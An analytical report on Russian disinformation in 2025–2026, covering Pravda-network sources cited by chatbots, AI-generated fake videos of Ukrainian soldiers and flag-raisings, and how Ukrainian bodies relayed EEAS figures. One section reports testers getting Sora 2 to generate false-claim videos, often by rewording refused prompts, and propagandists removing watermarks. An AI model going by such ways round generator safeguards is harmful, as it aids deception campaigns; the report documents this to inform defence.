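On 15 July 2025, EU governments added to a sanctions list created in October 2024 for Russia's "destabilising activities" (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443*, 2025). EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* names Shevchenko and Tigerweb among the additions and says Tigerweb spread pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, including France. This reason for the listing does not depend on whether anyone was trying to influence chatbots.

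The network was still publishing in the EU in 2026 despite the sanctions. Each EU country is responsible for blocking websites, and DFRLab found that enforcement can stall at the national level. Ukraine had sanctioned neither Tigerweb nor Shevchenko by April 2026, although the ZOV sites were aimed at its population.

Despite the sanctions, the EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation still class Portal Kombat as unattributed, as they do Storm-1516.

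### What AI developers can do

Of the chatbots ISD tested, only Gemini refused some of the biased or hostile questions on safety grounds, and it cited the fewest Russian state sources. Refusing is a crude solution, because a journalist may have good reasons to ask whether Ukrainian refugees have committed crimes.

Maristany de las Casas recommends that developers share a list of Russian state sources and either block them or label them clearly. NewsGuard notes that the operators keep adding domains and that the original articles would remain available elsewhere. In ISD's test, for instance, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A blocklist would still have stopped many of the direct links to Pravda sites that NewsGuard found, and users would have lost little because the network publishes nothing original.

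Labels would help with correct answers that still cite the network. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third treated the site's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a fabrication undeserved credibility. The researchers also suggest that search engines warn users about data voids and pass those warnings on to chatbots.

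Mistral did not immediately respond when Euronews asked about Le Chat's results. EU law may put more pressure on developers. The Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT was close to that number in October 2025. ISD also asked the European Commission to clarify how sanctions on Russian media apply to a chatbot's answers.

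The testers wrote the questions for all the tests, so the results can't show how often real users ask something that leads a chatbot to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let outside researchers estimate this.

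## AI-generated war videos and the tools behind them

In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian authorities and fact-checkers reported many videos in which AI had apparently generated everything, including the soldier, his uniform and his voice. Operation Overload, by contrast, adds cloned voices to genuine footage. The EEAS's fourth report does not describe these synthetic war videos, and it is unclear how many, if any, are among its 147 incidents involving AI or its 112 incidents against Ukraine.

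The EEAS report may have missed most of the AI-generated war videos. The largest wave began in November 2025, near the end of the period the report covers. The videos typically started on TikTok, whereas 88% of the EEAS's observables came from X. Copies did reach X, so the EEAS could have recorded some. Most of the videos' makers are unknown, which makes it harder to connect a video to Russian assets.

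### What the videos show

The best-known clips are about Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region that Russia was struggling to capture in November 2025. On 5 November, a post on X claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were surrendering there. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found an AI tool's watermark on the clips offered as proof. UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading* reports that the CCD described similar videos on TikTok as a Russian attack. Dozens of clips of soldiers surrendering or weeping spread across five platforms that month, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that they had millions of views before the platforms intervened.

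Other clips attack mobilisation, often through comedy. Detector Media's *AI-generated videos as a tool to discredit mobilization in Ukraine* describes clips of soldiers serving draft notices on infants and checking pregnant women's documents. Few viewers would believe the scenes with infants, but they still depict mobilisation as senseless and cruel. Ukrinform's *CCD warns of new wave of AI propaganda videos on social media* describes videos showing supposed members of parliament, police officers and soldiers as grotesquely fat.

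The videos' subjects followed events. During power cuts in January 2026, supposed soldiers complained about shortages of food and equipment, according to Kohanets's *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media*. Later fakes named real brigades, which makes a clip more believable but also lets investigators check it with the brigade. One in July showed soldiers of the 120th territorial defence brigade complaining about their commanders, according to LB.ua's *РФ поширила у мережі фейкове відео де дискредитують 120-ту бригаду тероборони* (2026). Another, in November, showed the "confession" of a soldier from the 104th brigade, which the CCD exposed as fake, according to UNN's *россияне выдумали "признание" бойца 104-й бригады ТрО* (2026).

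### The weeping 23-year-old

In one of the most popular clips, a young man in uniform sits crying in the back of a military vehicle. He says he is 23, has been mobilised and is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a town in the Donetsk region. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the clip seems to have first appeared on a TikTok account called @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of similar clips.

The story itself was wrong. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, but never to 23. Younger men can volunteer, so a real 23-year-old could have been at the front, but not as a conscript. Euronews cites a Ukrainian official who said in April 2025 that only several hundred had volunteered.

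The video also had visual errors. The soldier's helmet fitted badly and did not match standard Ukrainian equipment. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* points out that the camouflage on his sleeve changes as he raises his hands, and that a flat button on the helmet develops a sharp edge.

Such errors come from the way text-to-video models work. A model learns from a very large number of videos with descriptions. To make a clip, it typically starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's text, until a moving picture remains. It has no fixed design for the helmet, so small details can change from one frame to the next.

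Some of the account's other videos had the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video generator. Sensity AI, a company that detects synthetic media, told Euronews that Sora had produced the account's videos and that somebody had removed the watermark. The Kyiv Independent ran the clip through another detector, Hive Moderation, which indicated that the picture and sound came from Sora.

DW then searched for the face and found Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer from St Petersburg. Ivanov did not reply to DW, which could not establish whether he was involved in the clip. Another face that recurred on the account belonged to Aleksei Gubanov, a streamer and critic of Putin who lives in New York. Gubanov said somebody had used his face without his consent.

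People posted the clip hundreds of times in a dozen languages, and one copy on a Hungarian X account had at least 1.8 million views. Most of @fantomoko's videos had a few thousand views on TikTok, but the four most popular had at least 5.2 million between them. The account no longer existed by 10 November, and the fact-checkers do not say whether TikTok or the owner deleted it. Full Fact rated the clip as altered under its fact-checking arrangement with Facebook, but copies of such videos stayed up on Facebook and X after the TikTok originals had gone.

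### Why detection is getting harder

Many clips contain fewer clues that they are AI-generated. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray* covers 21 videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers, at least half of which have a Sora logo. Those that seemed to come from other generators had only subtle errors, such as simplified uniforms. Soldiers spoke Ukrainian in just eight of the 21, which is a weak reason for suspicion because many Ukrainians speak Russian.

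Espreso reports that the CCD looks for flickering around the face, unnatural shadows, strange lip movements and speech without natural pauses, then checks with detection software. Looking for these signs will probably become less useful as generators improve. A visible watermark is much better evidence, but Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* found Facebook users who believed a video despite its Sora logo. The uploader of one of the clips had written in the description that it was AI-generated.

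### Flags over villages that Russia had not captured

The best evidence of Russian state involvement concerns flag-raising videos, in which Russian soldiers wave a flag in a Ukrainian settlement to show that they have captured it. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) found at least 35 such videos between June and August 2026 that appeared to have been altered with AI. Most of the settlements were still under Ukrainian control at the end of August.

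The makers probably start with real footage of the settlement and use AI to insert a soldier with a flag. They cut between a close-up and a wide view, and pan or zoom so that the soldier is visible only briefly. Some also post a map of the location. Analysts usually test such videos by matching buildings and roads to satellite images, but here the buildings and roads do match because the settlement is real. The mistakes are in the inserted figures, such as an impossibly tall soldier in one video and a flag that melted into a roof in another.

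Russia's defence ministry, the state news agency TASS and the Telegram channels of military units were among those that mentioned Russian formations in suspected or confirmed AI footage. The official channel of the 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two suspected videos. If ISW is right about the videos, state bodies published or promoted AI footage, though this does not prove that the ministry ordered it or knew it was false.

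ISW thinks the practice began with military bloggers and some units, without central direction. Units that had missed their deadlines may have wanted to convince their own generals. One Russian source claimed that a regimental commander lost his post after his unit published a fake from the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz. If so, part of the audience was inside the Russian army, much as the Social Design Agency's statistics were meant for officials in Moscow.

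But the videos also suited the Kremlin. On 3 July, Putin used a staged meeting with commanders to exaggerate Russian gains in Kostyantynivka, and at least four suspected or confirmed AI videos set in the town appeared that day and the next. An aide said Putin emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July.

Commercial detection software flagged only 10 of the 35 videos as altered with high confidence. ISW believes the actual number is higher, because the software misses alterations that a trained person can see. But ISW's analysts could be wrong about some of the other 25, since odd shadows and sudden cuts also occur in authentic footage.

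### Propaganda, advertising money or both

The evidence about the crying soldiers is much weaker. NBC News could not determine who had made or posted its 21 videos, and nobody has publicly identified the owner of @fantomoko. The CCD still routinely attributes such clips to Russia. It has also claimed that studios associated with Russia's defence ministry and the GRU make fake videos about the Ukrainian army, according to Online.ua's *Russian studios, associated with MoD and GRU, create fake videos*. That may be true, but a studio can stage such scenes with actors, so the claim does not show who generated the AI clips.

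The CCD reported in Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* that Sensity AI had found more than 1,000 synthetic videos, which it considers parts of one system with different messages for different audiences. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) also presents the soldier videos as Moscow's work. Central planning could explain the similar themes, but so could many people copying a format that had brought others millions of views.

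Some of these videos were plausibly made for money. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic presenters and scripts written by language models to profit from interest in the war. In January 2026, one of its channels claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv, a claim that helps Russia whether or not anyone in Russia was involved.

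Videos of crying soldiers also attract viewers in other conflicts. PolitiFact examined AI videos of crying American soldiers and found a Facebook page with 31,000 followers that linked to a job website. The phone number in the website's registration was connected to earlier fraud campaigns.

An account can also change its purpose. UNN's *Holiday AI content as an influence tool* reports a CCD warning that Russians were registering TikTok accounts in bulk before Christmas and New Year, filling them with sentimental or funny AI videos, and switching to propaganda once they had followers. At first, such an account would look the same as one run only for clicks. A teenager who posts an AI video of a crying soldier to gain followers would not meet the EEAS's definition of foreign manipulation, even if the video does as much damage as propaganda.

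### How many there are

Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare* reports that the CCD recorded 191 Russian information operations with AI-generated content on social media between the start of 2025 and around April, with at least 84.5 million views. That is an average of about 442,000 views per operation, though a few operations may account for most of the total.

The centre gave examples instead of a definition:

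- videos with a false face or voice
- real videos with an AI voice or inserted scenes
- AI videos under the name of a news outlet or other organisation
- AI images of soldiers or their families, which can also serve to collect personal data
- emotional AI content, mainly on X, that promotes Russia

It did not explain what it counted as one operation, how it searched or how it established that Russia was responsible. The images of soldiers' families are hard to attribute because ordinary fraudsters make them too. The count also predates the Pokrovsk videos by about half a year, so it can't show how common those were.

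The CCD does not appear to have published a comparable total for all of 2025 or for 2026. It issued an analytical report on AI videos about the army in November 2025 and many individual warnings. One warning, which LB.ua covered in June 2026, was about AI videos on new TikTok and YouTube accounts. The CCD's largest published dataset is the 244,000 publications about Ukraine's accession to the EU that it collected between January 2025 and May 2026 for its joint report with the EEAS. That report gives no figure for how many of these were AI-made.

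In December 2025, the centre's head, Andriy Kovalenko, said that Russian bot farms were behind more than 67% of comments in Ukrainian Telegram channels. The headline of Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025) changed this to 67% of comments being generated by AI. Bot farms may well use AI, but they can also post text that people wrote.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checking organisations, has a more transparent count. Its members report how many fact-checks they published each month, which topics these covered and how many involved AI.

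| | Period | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | January to about April 2025 | Russian operations with AI content | 191 |
| EEAS | All of 2025 | Incidents worldwide | 147 of 540 involved AI (27%) |
| EDMO | September 2026 | Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | 235 of 1,525 involved AI (15%) |
| ISW | June to August 2026 | Flag-raising videos | 35 suspected, 10 with high confidence from software |

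The CCD found more AI operations in under four months than the EEAS found incidents involving AI worldwide in a year. The centre probably sees more of the Ukrainian internet, but it must also be counting smaller cases. EDMO's lower percentage is also compatible with the EEAS's findings, because fact-checkers deal with every kind of falsehood, including domestic rumours about health or migration, while the EEAS selects operations with links to Russia or China.

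EDMO's data suggest that AI-generated disinformation became more common in late 2025. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported that AI-generated disinformation reached its highest share yet that month, although only 101 of October's 1,722 fact-checks were about Ukraine. In November, when the Pokrovsk clips spread, the war was one of the two most targeted topics, and EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025) highlighted the growing use of AI in pro-Russian content.

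EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists videos of Ukrainians being dragged to the front among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe that September. This category also includes misleading material made without AI. EDMO counted 133 fact-checks about Ukraine that month but does not say how many involved AI. Because the figure counts fact-checks rather than fakes, a video debunked by ten organisations is presumably counted ten times, and one that no fact-checker notices is left out.

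### Sora and its safeguards

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic video clips with sound from typed descriptions, in autumn 2025, shortly before the wave of soldier videos. The company prohibited deception and graphic violence, blocked prompts that broke its rules, and added a moving watermark and hidden data about origin to the clips.

Each of these safeguards had gaps. NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims, five of which Russian operations had popularised, and it produced videos for 16. Rewording a refused prompt often helped. NBC News reporters also made videos of Ukrainian soldiers crying and surrendering. They found a clip with Sora's watermark in which a soldier appears to be shot in the head, despite the rule against graphic violence.

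These tests show what a determined user could obtain, but not how many attempts by real propagandists OpenAI blocked, which only the company would know.

The watermark helped fact-checkers when the makers left it in place, but some blurred it or covered it with text. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* notes that people can also remove the hidden data. OpenAI told NBC News that it blocks violating content before it reaches Sora's own video feed, but this does little against somebody who downloads a clip and posts it on TikTok.

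### Chinese and open-weight models

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in April 2026, but all 35 of ISW's suspected flag videos appeared after the closure. Developers could still use Sora through a programming interface, which OpenAI reportedly planned to shut down on 24 September. Detection software linked the flag videos to Sora and to Seedance, a generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ISW expects Russian users to rely more on Seedance or other models, perhaps including ones that the Russian government develops.

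Russia-linked actors have also used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for influence campaigns, according to OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, cited in Vlahčević Lisinski's *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (2026). DeepSeek does not generate video, but it could help with scripts and translations. In 2024, OpenAI reported that people behind Doppelgänger were using OpenAI's models. CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (2025) says the uses included writing headlines and editing articles.

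Vlahčević Lisinski treats the use of DeepSeek as part of a growing partnership between Moscow and Beijing. This is a weak inference, because anybody can use DeepSeek, and Russians used Sora, an American model, without help from the US government. OpenAI's reports are better evidence about its own customers than about other companies' customers, because OpenAI can examine the prompts people type into ChatGPT but normally can't see what they ask a competitor's model.

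Open-weight models run on users' own computers, so companies have no prompts to examine. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) also reports that Storm-1516 used such models for text. None of the investigators above traced a war video to an open-weight generator, but a clip from one would be harder to trace because it would have no compulsory watermark.

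### What the platforms removed

If the makers can switch generators, limiting the spread of their videos depends more on the sites where they post. According to the CCD, the videos usually first appear in a burst of uploads from anonymous TikTok accounts. TikTok's recommendation system then shows the most emotional clips to ordinary users, and other people copy them to Telegram, X and Facebook. Removing a clip is therefore most useful in the first hours.

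TikTok had removed every video in NBC News's collection that could be traced to a TikTok username. It said that over 90% of the rule-breaking content it removes has no views when it is taken down. That figure excludes rule-breaking content that TikTok never finds. @fantomoko's most popular clip had over 2.1 million views. YouTube deleted one channel after NBC News reported it, but kept two other videos, labelled as AI-generated, because they did not break its rules.

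Ukrainian requests to block content had limited success. Korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* covers a study of content about mobilisation from 1 February to 15 March 2026. Monitors asked platforms to block at least 159 channels and pages, and 29 pages were gone or inaccessible by the time they wrote the study. The blocked pages and posts had already received over 138 million views. That figure includes views of content made without AI, which the study does not count separately.

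## How Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation passed on the findings

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) publishes its own monitoring and also summarises other people's research for Ukrainians. On 20 March 2026, three days after the EEAS released its fourth report, the CCD posted a short summary of it on Telegram. The counts in the post are correct, but the CCD dropped China from the findings and cited an EU estimate of Russian spending that is not in the EEAS report. It also seems to have left out the finding that much of the AI-generated content was poor and had little effect. Some of the officials and news sites that repeated the figures made worse mistakes.

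### The statement and the report side by side

UNN's *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks* and Ukrainian News' *Ukraine among main targets of information attacks using AI elements* reproduce much of the statement in English. UNN writes that Russian actors "have fully mastered AI tools", while Ukrainian News writes only that they are "actively using" them. 112.ua's *540 Russian Info-Manipulation Cases Recorded by EU* also has "fully mastered", so the stronger wording is probably the CCD's own. The statement's date comes from Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*.

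| Subject | EEAS report | CCD statement, as quoted in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2025 | 540 | 540 |
| Incidents with AI | 147, up from 41 | 147, "three times more" than in 2024 |
| Incidents against Ukraine | 112 | 112 |
| Russia's share | 29% | About 30% |
| China's share | 6% | No figure |
| Unattributed incidents | 65%, with signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets | A "gray area", much of which may be Russian |
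| Who has embedded AI | Russian and Chinese actors | Russian actors |
| Money | About €1.56 billion for Russian state-controlled media in 2026 | "Billions of euros" on such operations, according to the EU |
| Effect of AI content | Often low quality, with limited impact | Wider audience at lower cost |
| Outlook for 2026 | Russian activity likely to intensify | Such operations likely to grow |
| Limits of the data | A selective sample | No mention |

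The roundings are harmless. AI incidents rose 3.6-fold, so "three times" understates the increase, and "about 30%" is a fair rounding of 29%.

The order of the figures is a bigger problem. The CCD first reported 147 incidents involving AI, then said Ukraine was the main target, with 112 incidents. Ukrainian News merged the two in its headline about "attacks using AI elements". A reader could easily conclude that most of the 112 incidents involved AI, but the EEAS has never published how many of them did.

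### How China disappeared

The EEAS wrote that "Russian and Chinese FIMI actors have fully embedded AI tools" in their operations, and Kaja Kallas makes the same point in the foreword. UNN presents the line about "Russian actors" as a quotation from the EEAS report, but the EEAS did not write that. The CCD could reasonably have told Ukrainians only about Russia, which is attacking them, without the line being presented as a quotation.

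The CCD treated the unattributed incidents the same way. According to UNN, it told readers that the EEAS thought a substantial part of the "gray area" might belong to Russian networks. This is probably true, because Storm-1516, Operation Overload and Portal Kombat all lack a formal attribution, and the EEAS attributed about five times as many incidents to Russia as to China. But it is the CCD's inference, not the EEAS's finding. Several of the unattributed sets are aligned with China, including Paperwall, which in 2025 had its largest expansion since 2023, mostly to reach Africa and the Middle East, as well as Southeast Asia and Australia.

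The CCD also called Russia the largest source of disinformation campaigns in the world. The EEAS attributed more incidents to Russia than to any other state, but its sample can't support a world ranking. Kallas (2026) said in *Keynote speech by HRVP Kaja Kallas at the 2026 Conference* that her service looks "predominantly at Russian and Chinese-backed interference".

### Where "billions of euros" may have come from

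The only current figure for Russian spending in the main discussion of Russia is the 2026 budget for state-controlled media, 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion), which the EEAS says is 7% more than in 2025. It is a poor measure of what Russia spends on manipulation abroad, because it leaves out covert contractors such as the Social Design Agency and presumably includes channels that Russians watch at home.

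In her speech on the day the report came out, Kallas gave a much larger sum, saying that Russia and China alone had invested "up to 11 billion euro" the year before. The same day, the Portuguese news agency Lusa reported separate EEAS estimates of around €1.6 billion for Russia and between €6 billion and €8.6 billion for China, in an article republished by Polskie Radio as *Social network X is the main channel of disinformation against the EU* (2026). These add up to at most €10.2 billion, slightly less than Kallas's maximum, and even at the lower figure for China, most of the money would be Chinese. The CCD may have taken the combined sum and left out China, as it did elsewhere in the statement, but no published evidence confirms this.

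A more charitable explanation is that the CCD meant total spending since the full-scale invasion in 2022, the period covered in its preceding sentence. At around €1.5 billion a year, Russia would have spent several billion by 2026. But EU officials have not been consistent about earlier years either. In 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Kaja Kallas*, Kallas said Russia had invested "over a billion euros" in its state-controlled outlets over the last few years. The EEAS now gives a higher figure for 2026 alone.

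Two more figures for Russian spending appeared in May 2026. UNN's *This year alone, the Russian Federation has allocated 1.5 billion euros* quotes Gediminas Navickas, deputy head of the EU delegation to Ukraine, who said Russia had allocated about €1.5 billion to influence operations abroad. UNN changed this to "information warfare against Ukraine" in its headline. Kohanets's *Russia Boosts Foreign Propaganda Budget by 54% to Record $1.85 Billion* reports that Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service put the budget for "foreign propaganda" at $1.85 billion, or about €1.6 billion at that month's exchange rates.

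The three amounts are so close that they may all describe the same part of the Russian budget. The EEAS calls it state media, Navickas calls it foreign influence, and the Foreign Intelligence Service calls it propaganda. But the Foreign Intelligence Service found an increase of 54% and the EEAS found one of 7%, so they must have compared the 2026 figure with different amounts for 2025.

### The missing finding about quality and engagement

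The EEAS found that much of the AI-generated content of 2025 was low-quality and that few real people engaged with it, which limited its impact. UNN and Ukrainian News do not mention this finding in their accounts of the CCD's statement. The CCD's original post probably left it out too, since both agencies reported the wider audience and lower costs and were unlikely to both omit the next point.

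The CCD wrote that AI helps Russia reach more people. This is consistent with the EEAS report, which expects translation and mass distribution to expand the reach of such content. But the CCD apparently passed on only what AI makes possible and left out how little the operators had achieved with it. 112.ua went further, concluding that AI "boosts their effectiveness", which is close to the opposite of what the EEAS found.

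Others share the blame with the CCD. Lusa's article, one of the more careful ones, names both countries and explains that the EEAS monitors only some regions and languages, but it also leaves out the low quality and engagement. The EEAS put this finding on page 14 and left it out of both Kallas's foreword and the executive summary. In her speech, Kallas instead said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Anyone who summarised the report from its opening pages and her speech would have got a more alarming picture than the analysts gave.

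This omission probably matters more to Ukrainians than the one about China. People who believe AI fakes are everywhere and effective may start to doubt genuine videos too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had given a similar reason for not covering every Operation Overload video.

### How the figures changed as others repeated them

On 25 March, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine published its own summary. It reported 540 incidents "involving artificial intelligence", three times the 180 it gave for the previous year. The EEAS's figures for the same two years are 147 and 41. The figure of 180 also differs from the usual total for 2024, which is 505.

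The figure of 180 most likely came from dividing 540 by three. UNN's account of the CCD's statement begins with 540 cases, "147 of which involved artificial intelligence, three times more than last year". The tripling refers to the 147, but a hurried reader can easily apply it to the 540. If the Foreign Intelligence Service relied on a text like this, it could have calculated the previous year's figure that way. The service has not explained where the 180 came from.

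The service reported attribution better than the CCD did. It included the 6% of incidents attributed to China and wrote that the unattributed incidents might involve Russian or Chinese entities. It also described a shift from large campaigns to "sustained, low-intensity influence", which is harder to reconcile with the EEAS's claim that attacks grew in frequency and intensity.

Odessa Journal's *EU warns of rising foreign information attacks, focus on Ukraine and NATO* repeated both wrong numbers. The same outlet published the correct 147 in another article, based on a report by the Polish broadcaster TVP World. It therefore reported that AI was involved in every incident in the first article and in about a quarter of them in the second.

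The second Odessa Journal article makes a smaller error when it says AI use "nearly tripled". A 259% increase means about 3.6 times the old figure, but somebody probably read it as 2.59 times. Like the CCD's statement, the article uses the words "fully mastered AI tools", but it applies them to both Russian and Chinese actors. The CCD may therefore have worked from a news article instead of the EEAS report, or two translators may have chosen the same word for "embedded".

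There is stronger evidence that Kohanets, who writes for UNITED24 Media, used a second-hand source. He quotes the EEAS as writing that Russian and Chinese actors "have fully implemented AI tools to speed up content production". The EEAS's English text has "embedded" instead of "implemented" and "accelerate" instead of "speed up". The whole sentence he quotes appears word for word in the Lusa article on Polskie Radio, so the quotation probably went from English into Portuguese and back. It keeps the original meaning and the mention of China.

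He made a different mistake with the percentages, writing that 29% of "attributed cases" were linked to Russia and 6% to China, when those are shares of all incidents. Russia was involved in over four fifths of the attributed incidents, so his wording greatly understates its role. The caption under the article's chart gives the shares correctly.

112.ua made the largest error in the other direction by attributing all 540 cases to Russia in its headline, though its article gives Russia's share as roughly 30%. The site took the story from the broadcaster UATV and quoted the CCD. None of these articles is independent confirmation of the EEAS's findings, since they are all based on the same report, several of them through the same Telegram post.

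### How far to trust the CCD

The CCD is well placed to study Russian operations against Ukrainians because its staff follow channels in Ukrainian and Russian that the EEAS, whose data come mostly from X, covers less well. The EEAS has also published the CCD's map of the ZOV network under its own name.

But the CCD is also part of a government at war, and the president appoints its head. Ukraine depends on foreign aid and wants stronger sanctions on Russia. Both are easier to argue for if the Russian threat looks large, and drawing attention to Chinese operations would help with neither.

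The statement of 20 March fits that position. Every change the CCD made to who was responsible pointed towards Russia, though it did not invent incidents, and one of its two roundings made the rise in AI use look smaller. A press officer choosing what matters to Ukrainian readers could write such a text without meaning to mislead anyone, but the changes are still a reason to check the CCD's summaries against the original wherever there is one. The CCD's own totals, such as the 191 operations with AI content that it reported in spring 2025, are harder to check because it did not publish its method.

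The EEAS also writes its announcements to persuade. It titled the announcement of its later joint report with the CCD *New joint report exposes desperate Russian attempts to derail Ukraine’s journey*, though neither organisation's analysis contains evidence that Russia is desperate.

A more serious concern is that a state body of this kind could treat criticism of its own government as foreign manipulation. The CCD writes in the joint report that the response to Russian operations must keep legitimate criticism of reforms separate from coordinated manipulation. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, writes in a foreword that the response should serve as protection against misinformation "rather than as censorship", and that officials must remain open to constructive criticism.

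The principle is sound but hard to apply, as some of the CCD's own examples show. In one, Telegram posts combined a statement by Zelensky on the importance of EU membership with a reminder from Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, that Ukraine must meet all the conditions. The posts concluded that the "honeymoon period" of support for Ukraine was over. In another, the commentator Anatolii Sharii argued that using frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine would burden European taxpayers and damage the EU's financial system.

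The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) calls Sharii's conclusions speculative. They may be, but an opponent of the plan in Brussels or Kyiv could make the same argument in good faith, and a Ukrainian journalist could have written about the honeymoon. By the EEAS's definition, such content is manipulation only if somebody spreads it deceptively and in coordination on behalf of a foreign actor. The EEAS and the CCD reproduce or link to the posts but give no data on how they spread, so readers have to take the CCD's word on that.

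### What each side contributed to the joint report

The EEAS and the CCD published *Beyond the Battlefield* in June 2026, three months after the Telegram statement. It covers operations against Ukraine's accession to the EU from January 2025 to May 2026. The CCD wrote the half about Ukrainian audiences, and the EEAS wrote the half about audiences in the EU. In a further joint section, they sort the Russian channels into the EEAS's four classes and compare the messages in Ukraine and the EU.

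The joint report is more cautious than the statement. Its methods note, which covers both organisations, describes the data as a selective sample. The EEAS's half links AI to a preference for volume over quality. The CCD thinks the main risk is that doubts about joining the EU will build up gradually among particular groups, such as people exhausted by the war, poorer people and those who get their news mainly from Telegram or short videos. It does not predict a collapse in Ukrainian support for membership.

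In March, the EEAS called Storm-1516 unattributed and Russia-aligned. In the jointly written section of the joint report, the two organisations go further and describe it as at least partly coordinated through a unit of the GRU, but they still list it among the unattributed channels.

For its half, the EEAS investigated around 80 incidents connected with Ukraine's accession or related themes. Those themes are broad and include Storm-1516's stories about corrupt Ukrainian leaders, which do not mention accession. In one video with the logo of an invented "Freedom Podcast", the operators accused Ukraine of reselling donated weapons to Colombian drug cartels. The video received more than two million views.

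The CCD's numbers are much larger. Using its own detection tool, it found 244,000 publications with 1.39 billion views, an average of about 5,700 each. Of the sources that published them, 2,660 showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as posting in sync, reacting to news in a coordinated way or artificially boosting content. Two pages later the number is 2,680, for a period one month shorter. A shorter period should not contain more sources, so one of the figures is probably a mistake or comes from an earlier version of the data.

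The CCD says it found the 244,000 publications by monitoring "the information environment around Ukraine's accession", and later calls them a "dataset of mentions". This suggests that they include ordinary news and debate as well as Russian propaganda. The CCD does not say how many of the publications or views came from the 2,660 suspect sources. The 1.39 billion views therefore do not measure how often people saw Russian manipulation, and the true figure could be far lower.

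The viewers may not all have been Ukrainian, either. The suspect sources were active on eight kinds of platform, including VKontakte, where most views would come from Russia and the occupied territories because Ukraine has banned the site. Some of the other views may have come from bots, since the CCD was looking for artificial amplification.

The Public wrote of *68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 2,660 sources of propaganda*, presenting the suspect sources as established propagandists. The CCD's wording is weaker. Signs of artificial amplification are a reason to look more closely at an account, but they don't prove that it spreads propaganda, since somebody else's bots can boost a channel without its owner's knowledge.

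### Why these counts do not add up with the 112

The joint report and the fourth EEAS report contain five figures about Ukraine that look as if they could be combined:

| Figure | Who counted | Period | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | EEAS | 2025 | Incidents that targeted Ukraine |
| About 80 | EEAS | January 2025 to May 2026 | Incidents connected with accession or related themes |
| 244,000 | CCD | January 2025 to May 2026 | Publications found with its detection tool |
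| 1.39 billion | CCD | January 2025 to May 2026 | Views of those publications |
| 2,660 | CCD | January 2025 to May 2026 | Sources with signs of inauthentic behaviour |

An incident from 2025 can be in both of the EEAS's counts, so they cannot be added to give a total of 192. The 80 are not a subset of the 112 either, because they include incidents from the first five months of 2026. In one from April, Storm-1516 used fabricated Eurostat data to portray Ukrainians as the main perpetrators of sexual crimes in the EU. Some of the 2025 incidents may also have had only Germany or Poland as their recorded target. The EEAS has not published how many incidents are in both counts.

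The CCD's 244,000 publications can't be converted into some 3,000 incidents by dividing by 80, the approximate average number of pieces of content the EEAS recorded per incident in 2025, because the two organizations collect content differently. The EEAS starts with a suspected operation and then records the content that belongs to it. The CCD's tool appears to start with a subject and collect whatever people publish about it, so most of that material may not belong to any operation. The CCD's larger numbers are therefore not evidence that the EEAS missed thousands of incidents, although it may well have missed many on Telegram.

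Both organisations recommend that Ukrainian and EU institutions regularly exchange data in a standard form, including technical traces of each operation and examples of content. If the CCD recorded its cases as incidents in the EEAS's format, analysts could remove duplicates and count how many operations against Ukraine each side had found without the other.
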